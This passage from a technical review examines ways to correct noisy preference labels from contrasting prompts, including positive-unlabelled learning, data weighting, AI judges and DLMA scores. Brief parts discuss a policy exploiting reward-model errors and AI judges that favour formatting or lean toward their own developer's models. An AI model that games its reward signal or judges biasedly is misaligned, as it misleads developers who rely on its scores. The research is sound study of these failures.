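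CleanRM could in principle handle the stock opening because its evidence comes from outside the noisy data. Its proof requires μ and ν to add up to less than one, and for responses with the opening they are 14% and 73%. The denominator, 1 − μ − ν, is then only 0.13, so the estimates would have to be very accurate. The proof also assumes that the method compares each response with very similar clean ones, both good and bad. A general-purpose embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, may capture an answer's topic much better than it captures the first two words. In that case CleanRM would average over responses with and without the opening and miss the pattern. Pan and colleagues have not tested it on artefacts of this kind, and they leave an extension to preference pairs for future work.

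### Weighting examples by their effect on trusted data

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, weight each preference pair without using error rates. They train a reward model for a while, measure its loss on a trusted target set, and calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered that loss, tracing the effect back through the training steps. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss and repeat the process. Driss and colleagues point out that other work on noisy labels uses inconsistencies within the data to look for corruption, whereas they measure whether an example helps with the target.

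The main training set held 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The target set held 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and programming, labeled by qualified people or by checks for correctness. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on the Arena data had a loss of 0.663 on new pairs from the target domain, hardly better than the 0.693 from guessing. Weighting lowered the loss to 0.557. Part of this improvement comes from finding relevant pairs rather than avoiding wrong labels, and the results do not separate the two effects.

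Driss and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash judge the Arena pairs, and it agreed with 68% of the human labels. The remaining 32% is not its error rate, because Arena's users make mistakes and have differing tastes. A reward model trained on 110,000 of these AI labels and 45,000 human ones did no better than one trained on the human labels alone. With weighting, the mixture beat either source by itself. The AI labels therefore contained useful information, but identifying it required trusted data.

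A smaller trusted set may be enough. Driss and colleagues compared training on all the available target-domain pairs with setting aside 250 to guide the weights and training on the rest. Setting 250 aside gave the lower loss for every total number of pairs they tried. They also fitted a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings of the request and both responses. The formula worked on new pairs and on reward models of up to seven billion parameters, so a developer would not have to repeat the compute-intensive step for each new dataset.

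These experiments did not use labels inferred from how responses were generated, but the method's confidence signal does not come from the noisy labels, so a consistent artefact has no built-in advantage. However, the weights cannot be negative, so the method can remove a wrong label's influence but cannot reverse the label. On pairs where only the bad response has the stock opening, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by about seven to one. The correct labels would need, on average, more than seven times the weight of the wrong ones for the good response to score higher. Only trusted pairs in which a response with the opening loses to a better answer could produce that difference in weights.

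## Does positive-unlabelled learning fit this kind of data?

The corrections so far treat every label as a possibly wrong judgement about which response is better. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning makes a weaker assumption, training a classifier on examples known to be positive and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. With contrasting prompts, a developer could treat the p− responses as unlabelled instead of bad, which is more accurate because some of them are good.

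### Learning without negative examples

A developer can estimate how often a classifier accepts bad responses without identifying any bad ones. Suppose the developer has some responses known to be good and 1,000 others, and knows that 400 of the 1,000 are good but not which ones. A classifier accepts 90% of the known good responses and 420 of the 1,000. If the known good responses are typical of the 400, about 360 of the 420 are good. The other 60 or so are bad, so the classifier wrongly accepts about 10% of the 600 bad responses.

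PU learning makes the same subtraction with a loss instead of a count. Let f(y) be the classifier's score for response y, with ℓ(f) as the loss if y is good and ℓ(−f) as the loss if it is bad. Four averages matter:

- G₊ is the average of ℓ(f) over the known good responses.
- G₋ is the average of ℓ(−f) over the same responses, the loss they would have if they were bad.
- U₋ is the average of ℓ(−f) over the mixture.
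- N₋ is the average of ℓ(−f) over the bad responses, which the developer cannot compute directly.

If a share π of the mixture is good, then U₋ = π · G₋ + (1 − π) · N₋. Rearranging gives

(1 − π) · N₋ = U₋ − π · G₋,

and the total loss on good and bad responses together becomes

π · G₊ + U₋ − π · G₋.

Every term now comes from data the developer has. The developer must know or estimate the share π, called the class prior. In the example, a prior of 30% would put the classifier's error rate on bad responses at 21%, while a prior of 50% would put it at −6%, which is impossible.

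The subtraction can go negative even with the right prior. A large neural network can memorise the known good responses and reject everything else. It then accepts all the known good responses and none of the 1,000, which makes the estimated error rate on bad responses −67%. The total loss is very low, although the classifier has learned nothing useful. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, prevent this by replacing the estimated loss on bad examples with

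max(0, U₋ − π · G₋).

If the estimate falls below zero on a batch of data, their algorithm takes a training step that pushes it back up.

They tested this fix on four datasets of images, text and other data, with 1,000 known positives in each. PU learning overfitted on all four without the fix. With it, PU learning beat an ordinary classifier trained on a limited number of labelled negatives on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. They also tested priors that were up to 20% too low or too high. Priors that were too low hurt performance more, and a slightly high one sometimes worked best.

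The method also assumes that the known positives are a fair sample of all positives, a condition called "selected completely at random". Suppose the known good responses all answered easy questions, and the classifier accepts 90% of those but only 60% of the 400 good responses in a mixture of 1,000. If it accepts 420 responses from the mixture, 240 are good and 180 are bad, so it wrongly accepts 30% of the 600 bad responses. The developer would calculate 10%, because they would assume that it accepts 90% of the good responses in the mixture too.

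### Treating p+ responses as the positives

The obvious way to apply PU learning to contrasting prompts is to treat the p+ responses as known positives and the p− responses as the unlabelled mixture. PU learning allows for good responses in the mixture, but it assumes that every known positive is good, and p+ also produces bad responses. If the "helpful" prompt yields an answer that recommends undiluted bleach, PU learning counts it as a confirmed good answer.

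Even apart from this, PU learning would not change how the classifier ranks responses. With the logistic loss and unlimited data, the estimated probability that response y is good is

π · p+(y) / p−(y).

The ideal Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of the same ratio, plus a constant. Multiplying every ratio by π changes the scale but not the order. In the stock-opening example, with π at 40%, the estimate is 15% for a good response without the opening and 107% for a bad response with it. The impossible 107% shows that the assumptions are false. The non-negative fix would keep the loss from falling without limit, but it uses the same two sets of responses, so it adds no new information about which response is better.

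### Two mixtures instead of one

This kind of data is a closer match for a method that treats both sets as unsorted and assumes only that one has a larger share of good examples. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier from Only Unlabeled Data* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) shows that a developer can recover the loss under correct labels from two such sets, but not from one.

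Let θ be the share of good responses from p+, and θ′ the smaller share from p−. Let π now be the share among the responses on which the developer will use the classifier. The total loss is the average over p+ responses of

a · ℓ(f) − b · ℓ(−f)

plus the average over p− responses of

c · ℓ(−f) − d · ℓ(f),

where

a = (1 − θ′)π / (θ − θ′), b = θ′(1 − π) / (θ − θ′),

c = θ(1 − π) / (θ − θ′), d = (1 − θ)π / (θ − θ′).

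If 60% of the p+ responses and 40% of the p− responses are good, and π is 50%, then a and c are 1.5 and b and d are 1. For good responses, the loss computed with the label "good" has a total weight of 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, and the loss computed with the label "bad" has a total weight of 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. For bad responses, the two weights are swapped. The result is half the loss on good responses plus half the loss on bad ones, as with correct labels.

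These weights have the same ratio as those in robust DPO at a 40% error rate, so the method amounts to the same correction applied to single responses. If every p+ response is good (θ = 1) and θ′ equals π, the formula reduces to the one for PU learning.

The correction gets harder as the two sets' shares of positives get closer. In a test by Lu and colleagues on handwritten digits, the error rate was 2.3% when the sets contained 90% and 10% positives, 3.0% at 80% and 20%, and 4.2% at 70% and 30%. Giving the method shares that were wrong by up to a fifth barely changed these results. But the gap between 60% and 40% is half the smallest gap in that test, and their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the gap.

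*Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021), which extends the method to more than two sets, notes that the shares cannot be found from unlabelled data without further assumptions. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) requires knowing only which of two sets has the larger share, and then estimates the shares from examples it can classify confidently. With contrasting prompts, this has the same weakness as looking for anchor points.

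A developer who only wants to rank responses may not need the shares. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that a classifier can be trained for a good AUC without the shares. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, which is close to what a reward model needs.

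Pairing the responses shows why this works. If 60% of p+ responses and 40% of p− responses are good, a pair with one response from each prompt has a good p+ response and a bad p− response 36% of the time, and the reverse 16% of the time. In the other 48% of pairs, both are good or both are bad. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) analyses training that always counts the response from the set with the larger share of good responses as better, as an inferred label does. With a symmetric loss, the wrong labels cancel out some of the correct ones, leaving 36% − 16% = 20% of the original signal. The pairs of equal quality add only a constant, so the best scores are the same as with correct labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) calls this a great practical advantage because it avoids estimating the shares.

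### Good answers must look alike

All these results assume that the choice between p+ and p− can affect how often good and bad responses appear, but not what either kind is like. Lu and colleagues' experiments met this condition by design because they drew both sets from the same pool of images, but contrasting prompts don't guarantee it.

An artefact breaks the condition, so pairs of equal quality no longer add only a constant. In the stock-opening example, 80% of the good p+ responses have the opening, compared with 20% of the good p− responses. When both responses are good, the label always favours the p+ response, which is more likely to have the opening. Nearly half of all pairs therefore contain no information about quality but still train the reward model to prefer the opening.

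Knowing the exact shares makes no difference. If p+ responses are 60% good and p− responses 40% good, and the condition holds, the distribution of good responses must be 3 · p+ − 2 · p−, and that of bad responses 3 · p− − 2 · p+. In the stock-opening example, this gives:

| Response | Implied share of good responses | Implied share of bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with the opening | 128% | −72% |
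| Bad, with the opening | 72% | −28% |
| Good, without the opening | −28% | 72% |
| Bad, without the opening | −72% | 128% |

The correction treats the opening as if it were quality. With the logistic loss, the negative shares make scores grow without limit, as in robust DPO.

The impossible numbers lead to a useful test of the condition. If it holds, no classifier can correctly guess which prompt produced a single response more than ½ + (θ − θ′)/2 of the time, which is 60% here. In the example, a classifier that only checks the opening is right 80% of the time. A developer could estimate θ and θ′ from a trusted sample, train a classifier to guess the prompt, and compare its accuracy on new responses with this limit. An accuracy well above the limit would mean that responses from the two prompts differ in more than the share that are good, though the test would not identify the other difference.

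The extra difference could be harmless, for example if the good responses from p+ are excellent and those from p− are only adequate. A dataset with an artefact can also pass the test if the artefact is weak enough to stay within the limit. But some datasets would fail badly, such as the mathematics answers that Curci and colleagues could separate by formatting alone.

### Demonstrations and robots

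Researchers have used PU learning to train reward models since at least 2019, though none of the five studies below applied it to labels from contrasting prompts. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) used it to improve the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning. As the agent improves, many of its attempts succeed, but the discriminator still has to distinguish them from the expert's, which it can only do by relying on irrelevant details such as the lighting.

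Xu and Denil treated the expert's demonstrations as positive examples of success and the agent's attempts as unlabelled. They tested this on a simulated walker and on a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack two cubes. On the walker, ordinary adversarial imitation did about as well as the positive-unlabelled (PU) version. On lifting, the PU version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, it beat the ordinary method by a wide margin but fell short of the expert.

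The class prior had a large effect. On the lifting task, the discriminator classified almost everything as failure when the prior was low and almost everything as success when it was high. A prior of 50% worked best. Xu and Denil kept the prior fixed, although the true share of successes rises as the agent improves.

Another experiment tested something close to an artefact by giving the surrounding objects different shapes in the demonstrations and the agent's environment. A discriminator could then identify the source from those objects alone. The positive-unlabelled versions still did better than the ordinary ones.

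The non-negative fix is a likely explanation. Once the discriminator accepts only a share π of the agent's attempts, rejecting more of them no longer lowers the loss. This limits how far the discriminator can exploit an artefact. But the fix does not determine which attempts the discriminator accepts, and Xu and Denil point out that this depends on the classifier's tendencies. With contrasting prompts, the p− responses accepted first would probably be those that most resemble p+ responses, and these could be the ones with the stock opening.

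Xu and Denil also used PU learning to detect where a reward model is unreliable. They treated the states used to train the reward model as positives and the states the agent visited as unlabelled. The agent received no reward in states that a discriminator classified as unreliable. In one case, the agent dropped the banana while the gripper was outside the camera's view, and the ordinary reward model kept giving the agent a high reward. With the discriminator, the reward stopped as soon as the gripper left the view. A similar check might stop a language model from exploiting a reward model's errors on unusual text, but it would not correct errors that the reward model had learned from ordinary responses.

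*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to robots that learn only from stored recordings. It again treated demonstrations as positive and the other recordings as unlabelled. The method, ORIL, learns a reward by contrasting the two sets, scores all the recordings with it and trains a policy on the result. On four tasks with a robot arm, ORIL's policies obtained 20% to 100% more reward than policies trained to copy the recorded behaviour.

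Part of that gain came from other components. On a block-sliding task, the average return was 214 with PU learning and 173 without it. On a banana-stacking task, it was 257 with PU learning and 232 without it. Copying the recordings reached at most 181 on sliding and 210 on stacking. The conditions also suited PU learning unusually well, because the positives were a fair sample of all successes. Żołna and colleagues used the true rewards to find the successful recordings, then chose some of them at random as demonstrations.

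Another method, TRAIL, directly discourages the discriminator from using artefacts. It trains the discriminator to be unable to distinguish the sources using the first ten observations of a recording, when the robot has not yet done anything meaningful. TRAIL scored 224 on sliding, slightly better than PU learning, and 178 on stacking, which was much worse. It requires the developer to know which part of the data contains no information about quality. That is easy to decide when a robot has barely moved, but harder for the first sentence of an answer.

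### Findings missing from chest X-ray reports

Doctors often leave findings out of X-ray reports, especially findings unrelated to the reason for the X-ray. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists re-examine a set of images. When at least one radiologist saw an enlarged heart, the original report did not mention it 44% of the time. The figure was 38% for a partly collapsed lung and 11% for fluid around the lungs.

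A model trained on reports that leave out findings learns to leave them out too. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore counted a finding as positive if the report mentioned it and as unlabelled if it did not. A language model then edited a draft report into two versions, one with the finding and one without. If the original report mentioned the finding, they treated the version with the finding as better. Otherwise the preference was unknown, and they used the positive-unlabelled (PU) formula in the DPO loss in place of the missing label. They called the method PU-DPO.

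The label in each pair comes from a doctor's report rather than from the prompt that produced the text. Both versions are edits of the same draft, so they should also differ in few other ways, and the researchers discarded pairs if an edit changed the length too much. Contrasting prompts usually produce two separate answers, which can differ in many more ways unrelated to the label.

In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues removed mentions of a finding at random from up to 30% of the reports that contained it. When 30% were altered, PU-DPO still detected 76% to 77% of the true cases. Ordinary DPO missed more cases as the rate rose, and Dr-DPO, a distributionally robust method, also missed many. The researchers gave PU-DPO the correct class prior of 50%, which the other methods do not use.

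On real omissions, tested with 500 images labelled by five radiologists, PU-DPO generally recovered more of the omitted findings than DPO did, but not more of the enlarged hearts. PU-DPO's main assumption is that the known positives are a fair sample of all positives. A statistical test found that reported cases of enlarged hearts looked different from unreported ones, which violates this assumption, but found no such difference for the other two findings. Doctors may well mention the obvious cases and skip the mild ones. The number of images was too small for firm conclusions.

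### Other people's writing as unlabelled data

The study closest to using inferred labels is *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, in which Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to write like a particular user. They treated that user's texts as positive and other users' texts as unlabelled, so the label depended only on who wrote the text, not on anyone's judgement of it.

Treating the other users' texts as negative would teach the model to avoid everything the users have in common, including competent writing. The C-BPO method subtracts a share α of the target user's loss, as in the positive-unlabelled formula, and uses the non-negative fix. The tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct on five writing tasks and scored the output with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with what the user wrote.

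| Task | Imitating the user's texts | Other users' texts as negatives (BCO) | DPO with rejected texts from the model (CoPE) | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

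On every task, using other users' texts as plain negatives was slightly worse than ignoring them. With the PU correction, the same kind of data helped. C-BPO also tracks the average reward of the two groups separately, so the correction may not account for the whole gain over BCO.

The researchers acknowledge that the unlabelled texts are not literally a mixture of the target user's writing and something else, and they reinterpret the class prior, α, as a measure of how much the users' preferences overlap. The best-performing α was higher when they chose other users who resembled the target and lower when they chose very different ones.

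C-BPO's success is weak evidence that PU learning can remove artefacts, because personalisation has the opposite aim. It is supposed to teach a model the habits that set one writer apart from others. If the target user began every review with "Great question!", C-BPO ought to learn the phrase. A developer who wants helpful answers needs the reward model to ignore such habits when they do not make an answer better.

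### Checking the verdicts of AI judges

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses positive-unlabelled learning to correct labels given by an AI judge. The positives are comparisons in which people have confirmed which response is better. The unlabelled data are the judge's unchecked verdicts, some of which are wrong. The labels again come from comparing the responses, not from the prompts that produced them.

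The method, PUAudit, uses optimal transport instead of the PU loss. It represents each comparison by the difference between the embeddings of the winning and losing responses, matches the human-confirmed comparisons with only part of the unchecked ones, and reverses the verdicts that match poorly. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much to match from the judge's rate of agreement with people on a held-out sample. This rate plays the role of the class prior.

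The benefit depended on the judge. For Mistral-7B, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 percentage points on all six question types. For the better judge, Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 2 to 7 points on four types and fell by less than a point on the other two. For Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, it rose by about 3 points on two types but fell from 64% to 52% on a third.

Zhang and colleagues also made responses longer, changed their emotional tone or added distracting text, without changing the substance. PUAudit recovered much of the agreement that the judges lost. This result is more encouraging for dealing with artefacts than those of the other studies, but the method relied on information from outside the unlabelled data. Its default embeddings come from a reward model already trained on preference data, and its proof assumes that superficial biases and differences in quality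 point in nearly unrelated directions in those embeddings. If p+ gives its responses a consistent style that the embeddings cannot separate from quality, the method could keep wrong labels and reverse correct ones.

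## When is it better to judge, filter or regenerate the pairs?

A developer can improve the pairs instead of fixing the reward model's training. The developer can have a judge compare the responses, drop doubtful pairs, or generate new pairs with better prompts. The choice depends mainly on how good the available judge is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the labels.

### Replacing the labels with a judge's verdicts

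When Yang and colleagues had the LLaMA models relabel RLCD's own pairs, GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with those trained on the inferred labels:

| GPT-4 prefers the policy trained on inferred labels | 7B data and judge | 30B data and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness requests | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

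The 7B model was much better at writing two different responses than at recognising which was better. At 30B this advantage had almost disappeared, and the judge's labels were clearly better for outlines. Yang and colleagues suggest combining inferred labels with the judge's labels at that size, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

Geng and colleagues found that replacing the size labels in delta learning with GPT-4o's verdicts barely changed the average score (62.9 against 63.4), but scores on some benchmarks changed more. GPT-4o's labels led to a better score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7), which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They led to a worse score on AlpacaEval 2, probably because that benchmark penalises the longer answers that GPT-4o's labels encouraged. A developer who cared mostly about truthfulness might therefore have preferred GPT-4o's labels.

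For mathematics, a script can check the final answer. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B on pairs that favoured s1-7B's solutions over s1-3B's, without checking any answers. They also trained it on pairs of solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, that favoured correct answers over incorrect ones. The two sets of pairs improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics by similar amounts. This is encouraging for size labels, but the sets differed in the source of their solutions as well as in their labels, so the result doesn't show that checking the answers was useless.

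The experiment with reversed labels, which used only solutions from Nemotron-4B, also included pairs in which both solutions were incorrect. Training on these pairs raised the average mathematics score from 71.1% to 71.9%, compared with 73.0% for training on pairs that preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones. On science and engineering questions outside the training data, scores were 57.3% and 57.1% for the two training sets in which the rejected solutions were incorrect, and 56.7% and 56.6% for the two in which they were correct. Checking answers seems to help, but only by about a percentage point in this setting.

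### How accurate are current AI judges?

A judge can be much less reliable on open-ended answers than on questions with known answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts, including ties, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, covering relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of twelve AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have scored 66.0%, largely because people called most pairs a tie on safety and truthfulness. The judges also gave reasons that supported their own verdicts even when people disagreed, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a verdict is right.

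In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the best of five judges agreed with people 71.0% of the time on 400 conversations, also counting ties. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But a newer or more expensive model is not always a better judge. In *RankJudge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A judge's accuracy also varies between benchmarks. A strong commercial judge in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) was right 61.5% of the time on one and 86.8% on another. Judges do best when they have a reference answer to check against. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the accepted answers to puzzles and asked them to mark other models' solutions. Any two of them agreed on 95% to 97% of the verdicts, and none favoured its own developer's models by as much as one point.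 Opus 4.8 had favoured Anthropic's models by 1.4 points when it had only fragmentary reference answers.

For a developer worried about artefacts, a judge's biases matter more than its average accuracy. Soumik gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. Four judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. A judge with this bias would probably approve many wrong labels in a dataset where p+ produces more formatting than p−.

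Length bias is less uniform. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B clearly favoured the longer one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Ten of the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose longer responses more often than people did. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of the longer summaries were presumably better because they contained more. *CLM-as-a-Judge* avoids this ambiguity by using only pairs in which the shorter response was correct. A generative judge chose the longer response in 34% of these pairs, and a reward model did so in 8%.

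The order of the responses can also affect the verdict. Soumik found almost no effect, but in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) general-purpose models lost 8 to 24 percentage points of accuracy when a verdict had to be correct in both orders. Judging each pair in both orders, and recording a tie if the verdicts differ, removes this problem but requires twice as many judgments.

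A harder problem is that a judge's error rate can depend on which model wrote the text. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared four judges' decisions about whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks with the outcomes recorded by the test environment. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a Claude agent's failed conversations as successes 22.8 points more often than it did GPT-4o's failures on the same tasks. GPT-6 Sol erred in the opposite direction, recognising the Claude agent's successes 22.8 points less often than GPT-4o's. If one model writes all the preferred responses, a judge that too readily accepts that model's failures will tend to confirm the inferred label even when it is wrong.

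Developers can choose a judge whose biases differ from those of the labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that all except Skywork had a length bias. According to the paper, accuracy alone can hide such differences.

### Keeping only the pairs on which judge and label agree

A cautious developer might keep the inferred labels and use the judge only to drop doubtful pairs, as Kim and colleagues did in ALMoST. This usually raises the share of correct labels, but it can leave in an artefact that rejudging every pair would remove.

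In the stock-opening example, suppose a judge is right about 75% of the pairs that differ in quality, whether or not a response begins with "Great question!" Keeping only the pairs on which the judge and the label agree adds log(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10 points, to the ideal reward for being good. That reward rises from 0.81 to 1.91 points, but the opening is still worth 2.77. On pairs where only the bad response has the opening, 70% of the remaining labels are therefore wrong. The good response in these pairs would get the higher reward only if the judge were right more than 88% of the time.

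If the developer discards the inferred labels and uses the same judge's verdicts instead, the reward model gives no points for the opening and 1.10 points for being good, so it ranks every good response above every bad one. Keeping only the pairs where the judge agrees with the inferred label is safe when the labels' errors are random. When those errors are systematic, even a mediocre judge may be better on its own if its errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. A judge biased toward the opening would lose this advantage.

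Some checks can find errors without comparing the responses. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a paper on a model trained to evaluate other models' answers, reports that when a language model was prompted to argue for the wrong verdict, 23.7% of its texts did not match that verdict, compared with 0.8% when it was prompted to argue for the correct one. Similarly, with contrasting prompts, a model trained to be helpful may ignore the instruction to be unhelpful. A developer could check whether each p− response follows its prompt and drop or regenerate those that don't. This would remove some pairs with two good responses, but not pairs where the p+ response is bad.

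### DLMA's self-rewarding score

Liu and colleagues evaluate the pairs without asking a model for a verdict. In their method, Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA), a model writes response a₁ under p+ and response a₂ under p−. DLMA then measures how likely the model was to write each response under each prompt and calculates

R = log[π(a₁|p+) / π(a₁|p−)] − log[π(a₂|p+) / π(a₂|p−)].

R is the difference between the two responses' log density ratios. A large positive R means that the responses fit the prompts that produced them much better than they fit the opposite prompts.

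DLMA uses the score as a margin in DPO. Let g be the lead of a₁ over a₂ in the policy's implicit reward. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(g), while DLMA minimises

−log σ(g − 0.2 · R),

after limiting R to between −40 and 40. When training begins, g is zero and every pair has the same influence under ordinary DPO. With DLMA, a pair with a score of 30 has about twice that influence, and one with a score of −10 has about a quarter of it. At −40 the pair has almost no influence, but DLMA never reverses the label. It works like a soft filter.

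Removing the score from the method made the results somewhat worse. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the full version's answers 30% of the time and those of the version without the score 17% of the time, with 53% ties. Writing both responses under the same prompt hurt the results more, with the full version winning 53% of comparisons and losing 24%. The contrast between the prompts therefore seems to matter more than the score.

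On the same dataset, GPT-4 preferred the p+ response in 35% of pairs with a score between 0 and 10, rising to 80% of pairs with a score above 30. Liu and colleagues do not state how they counted ties here, but their other GPT-4 comparisons allow them, so the 35% does not necessarily mean that the p− response was usually better. The rise is still good evidence that the score carries information about quality. But the score is summed over all the words of a response, so long responses can reach extreme scores more easily, and GPT-4's preference for longer responses may explain part of the trend.

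Even a low score of 5 means a 99.3% probability that a₁ came from p+ and a₂ from p−, rather than the reverse. The model can therefore identify with near certainty which prompt produced which response, even where GPT-4 rarely judges the p+ response better.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a positive score identified the better response:

| Method | Agreement with GPT-4, model's own pairs | Agreement with GPT-4, pairs from other sources |
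|---|---|---|
| Score from Llama 2 7B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Score from Llama 2 13B | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 7B as judge | 55.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 13B as judge | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B as judge | 64.9% | 64.8% |

On the models' own pairs, the score was much more accurate than even a 70B model's verdicts. People who labelled 1,000 of these pairs agreed with the score about 80% of the time, but with GPT-4 87.4% of the time. A developer who can afford a judge as good as GPT-4 would probably get better labels from the judge.

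Part of the score's accuracy comes from how the pairs were made. Most scores on contrasting pairs were above zero, and a score above zero only agrees with the inferred label. The score does provide some information beyond the label, because higher scores also went with better responses when both responses came from the same prompt.

The score was hardly better than guessing on text from other sources. Liu and colleagues explain that a model's own responses differ mainly in the quality that the prompts change, while responses from elsewhere also differ in many other ways. Contrasting prompts can introduce these other differences into a model's own responses too.

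### Can the same prompts detect their own artefacts?

If p+ causes a stock opening, it also makes that opening more probable when DLMA calculates the score. In the stock-opening example, a bad response with the opening scores 1.96 points higher than a good one without it. On such pairs, a filter that dropped negative scores would drop every correct label and keep every wrong one.

Using the score as a margin has the same weakness. With unlimited data from one pair of prompts, ordinary DPO would learn leads equal to R. DLMA adds 0.2 · R to each lead, so it would learn 1.2 · R wherever the limits on the score don't apply. This leaves the ranking unchanged but increases the wrong lead from 1.96 to 2.35 points. DLMA's benefit must therefore come from limited data, where one label per pair is noisy and the score measures the strength of the contrast.

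A score from a differently worded pair of prompts might do better. If the new prompts don't encourage the opening, the good response would score higher and the developer would notice that the score disagrees with the label. But the two prompt pairs could still share an artefact, such as politeness or length. Liu and colleagues did not test this use of the score.

### Selecting pairs by the size of the difference

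A filter can also select the most informative pairs instead of the mislabeled ones. Lee and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B rate 16,500 pairs of mathematical solutions from s1-32B and s1-3B on five qualities. They then trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs in which the larger model's solution outscored the smaller model's by the most on one quality.

With 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose by up to 2.3 percentage points on hard mathematics problems. With 5,000 pairs, it came within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. Step coherence, or whether each step follows from the last, was most consistently the best criterion for selecting pairs. Lee and colleagues compared these subsets with the full set, not with 5,000 random pairs, so the result may partly mean that 5,000 pairs are enough, however they are chosen. The method reduces the amount of training but not of judging, since the judge had to rate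 all 33,000 solutions five times each.

Selecting the pairs with the largest rated differences also has a risk that this experiment could not reveal. If the judge rates responses with headings higher and the larger model uses more headings, the selected pairs will be those where the headings differ most.

### Generating cleaner pairs

If the developer knows what the artefact is, removing it from the text may be enough. In the example, a script could delete "Great question!" from every response. The labels on pairs that differ in quality would still be wrong 31% of the time, but the errors would no longer favour bad responses with the opening. The ideal reward would then rank every such pair correctly. Finding all the artefacts is harder. In the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues, matching length and cleaning up formatting barely helped.

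Matching the wording of the prompts prevents some artefacts. In an additional experiment on harmlessness, Yang and colleagues used only four closely matched pairs, such as "(harmless response)" and "(harmful response)". In 80.3% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy less harmful than the one trained with AI judging. But the policy often gave answers unrelated to the conversation, since that is an easy way to avoid harm. Well-matched prompts can still produce a bad reward if they describe only part of what the developer wants.

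Liu and colleagues also tried clearly unmatched prompts. Their p+ listed ten rules on matters such as safety, privacy and accuracy, while p− briefly asked for helpful and detailed answers. They report effects similar to those of short, matched prompts. An overall comparison could easily miss an artefact, so this finding is weak evidence against matching.

Varying the wording can dilute an artefact that comes from one prompt pair, but not one that all the prompts share. Suppose the developer uses four prompt pairs equally often and only one has the problem with the opening. If half of all responses under the other three have the opening anyway, the share of wrong labels among pairs where only the bad response has it falls from 88% to 44%, so most labels favour the good response. If only 5% of responses under the other three have the opening, 66% of the labels are still wrong, because those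 prompts supply too few examples to outweigh the faulty pair.

Deliberately damaging good responses is a riskier way to generate pairs. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that handles images and text, explains that a reward model trained on such pairs tends to learn the pattern of the edits and often generalises badly. Instead of damaging good responses, the developers sampled several ordinary responses to questions with known answers and had existing models check them.

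### How strong should the contrast be?

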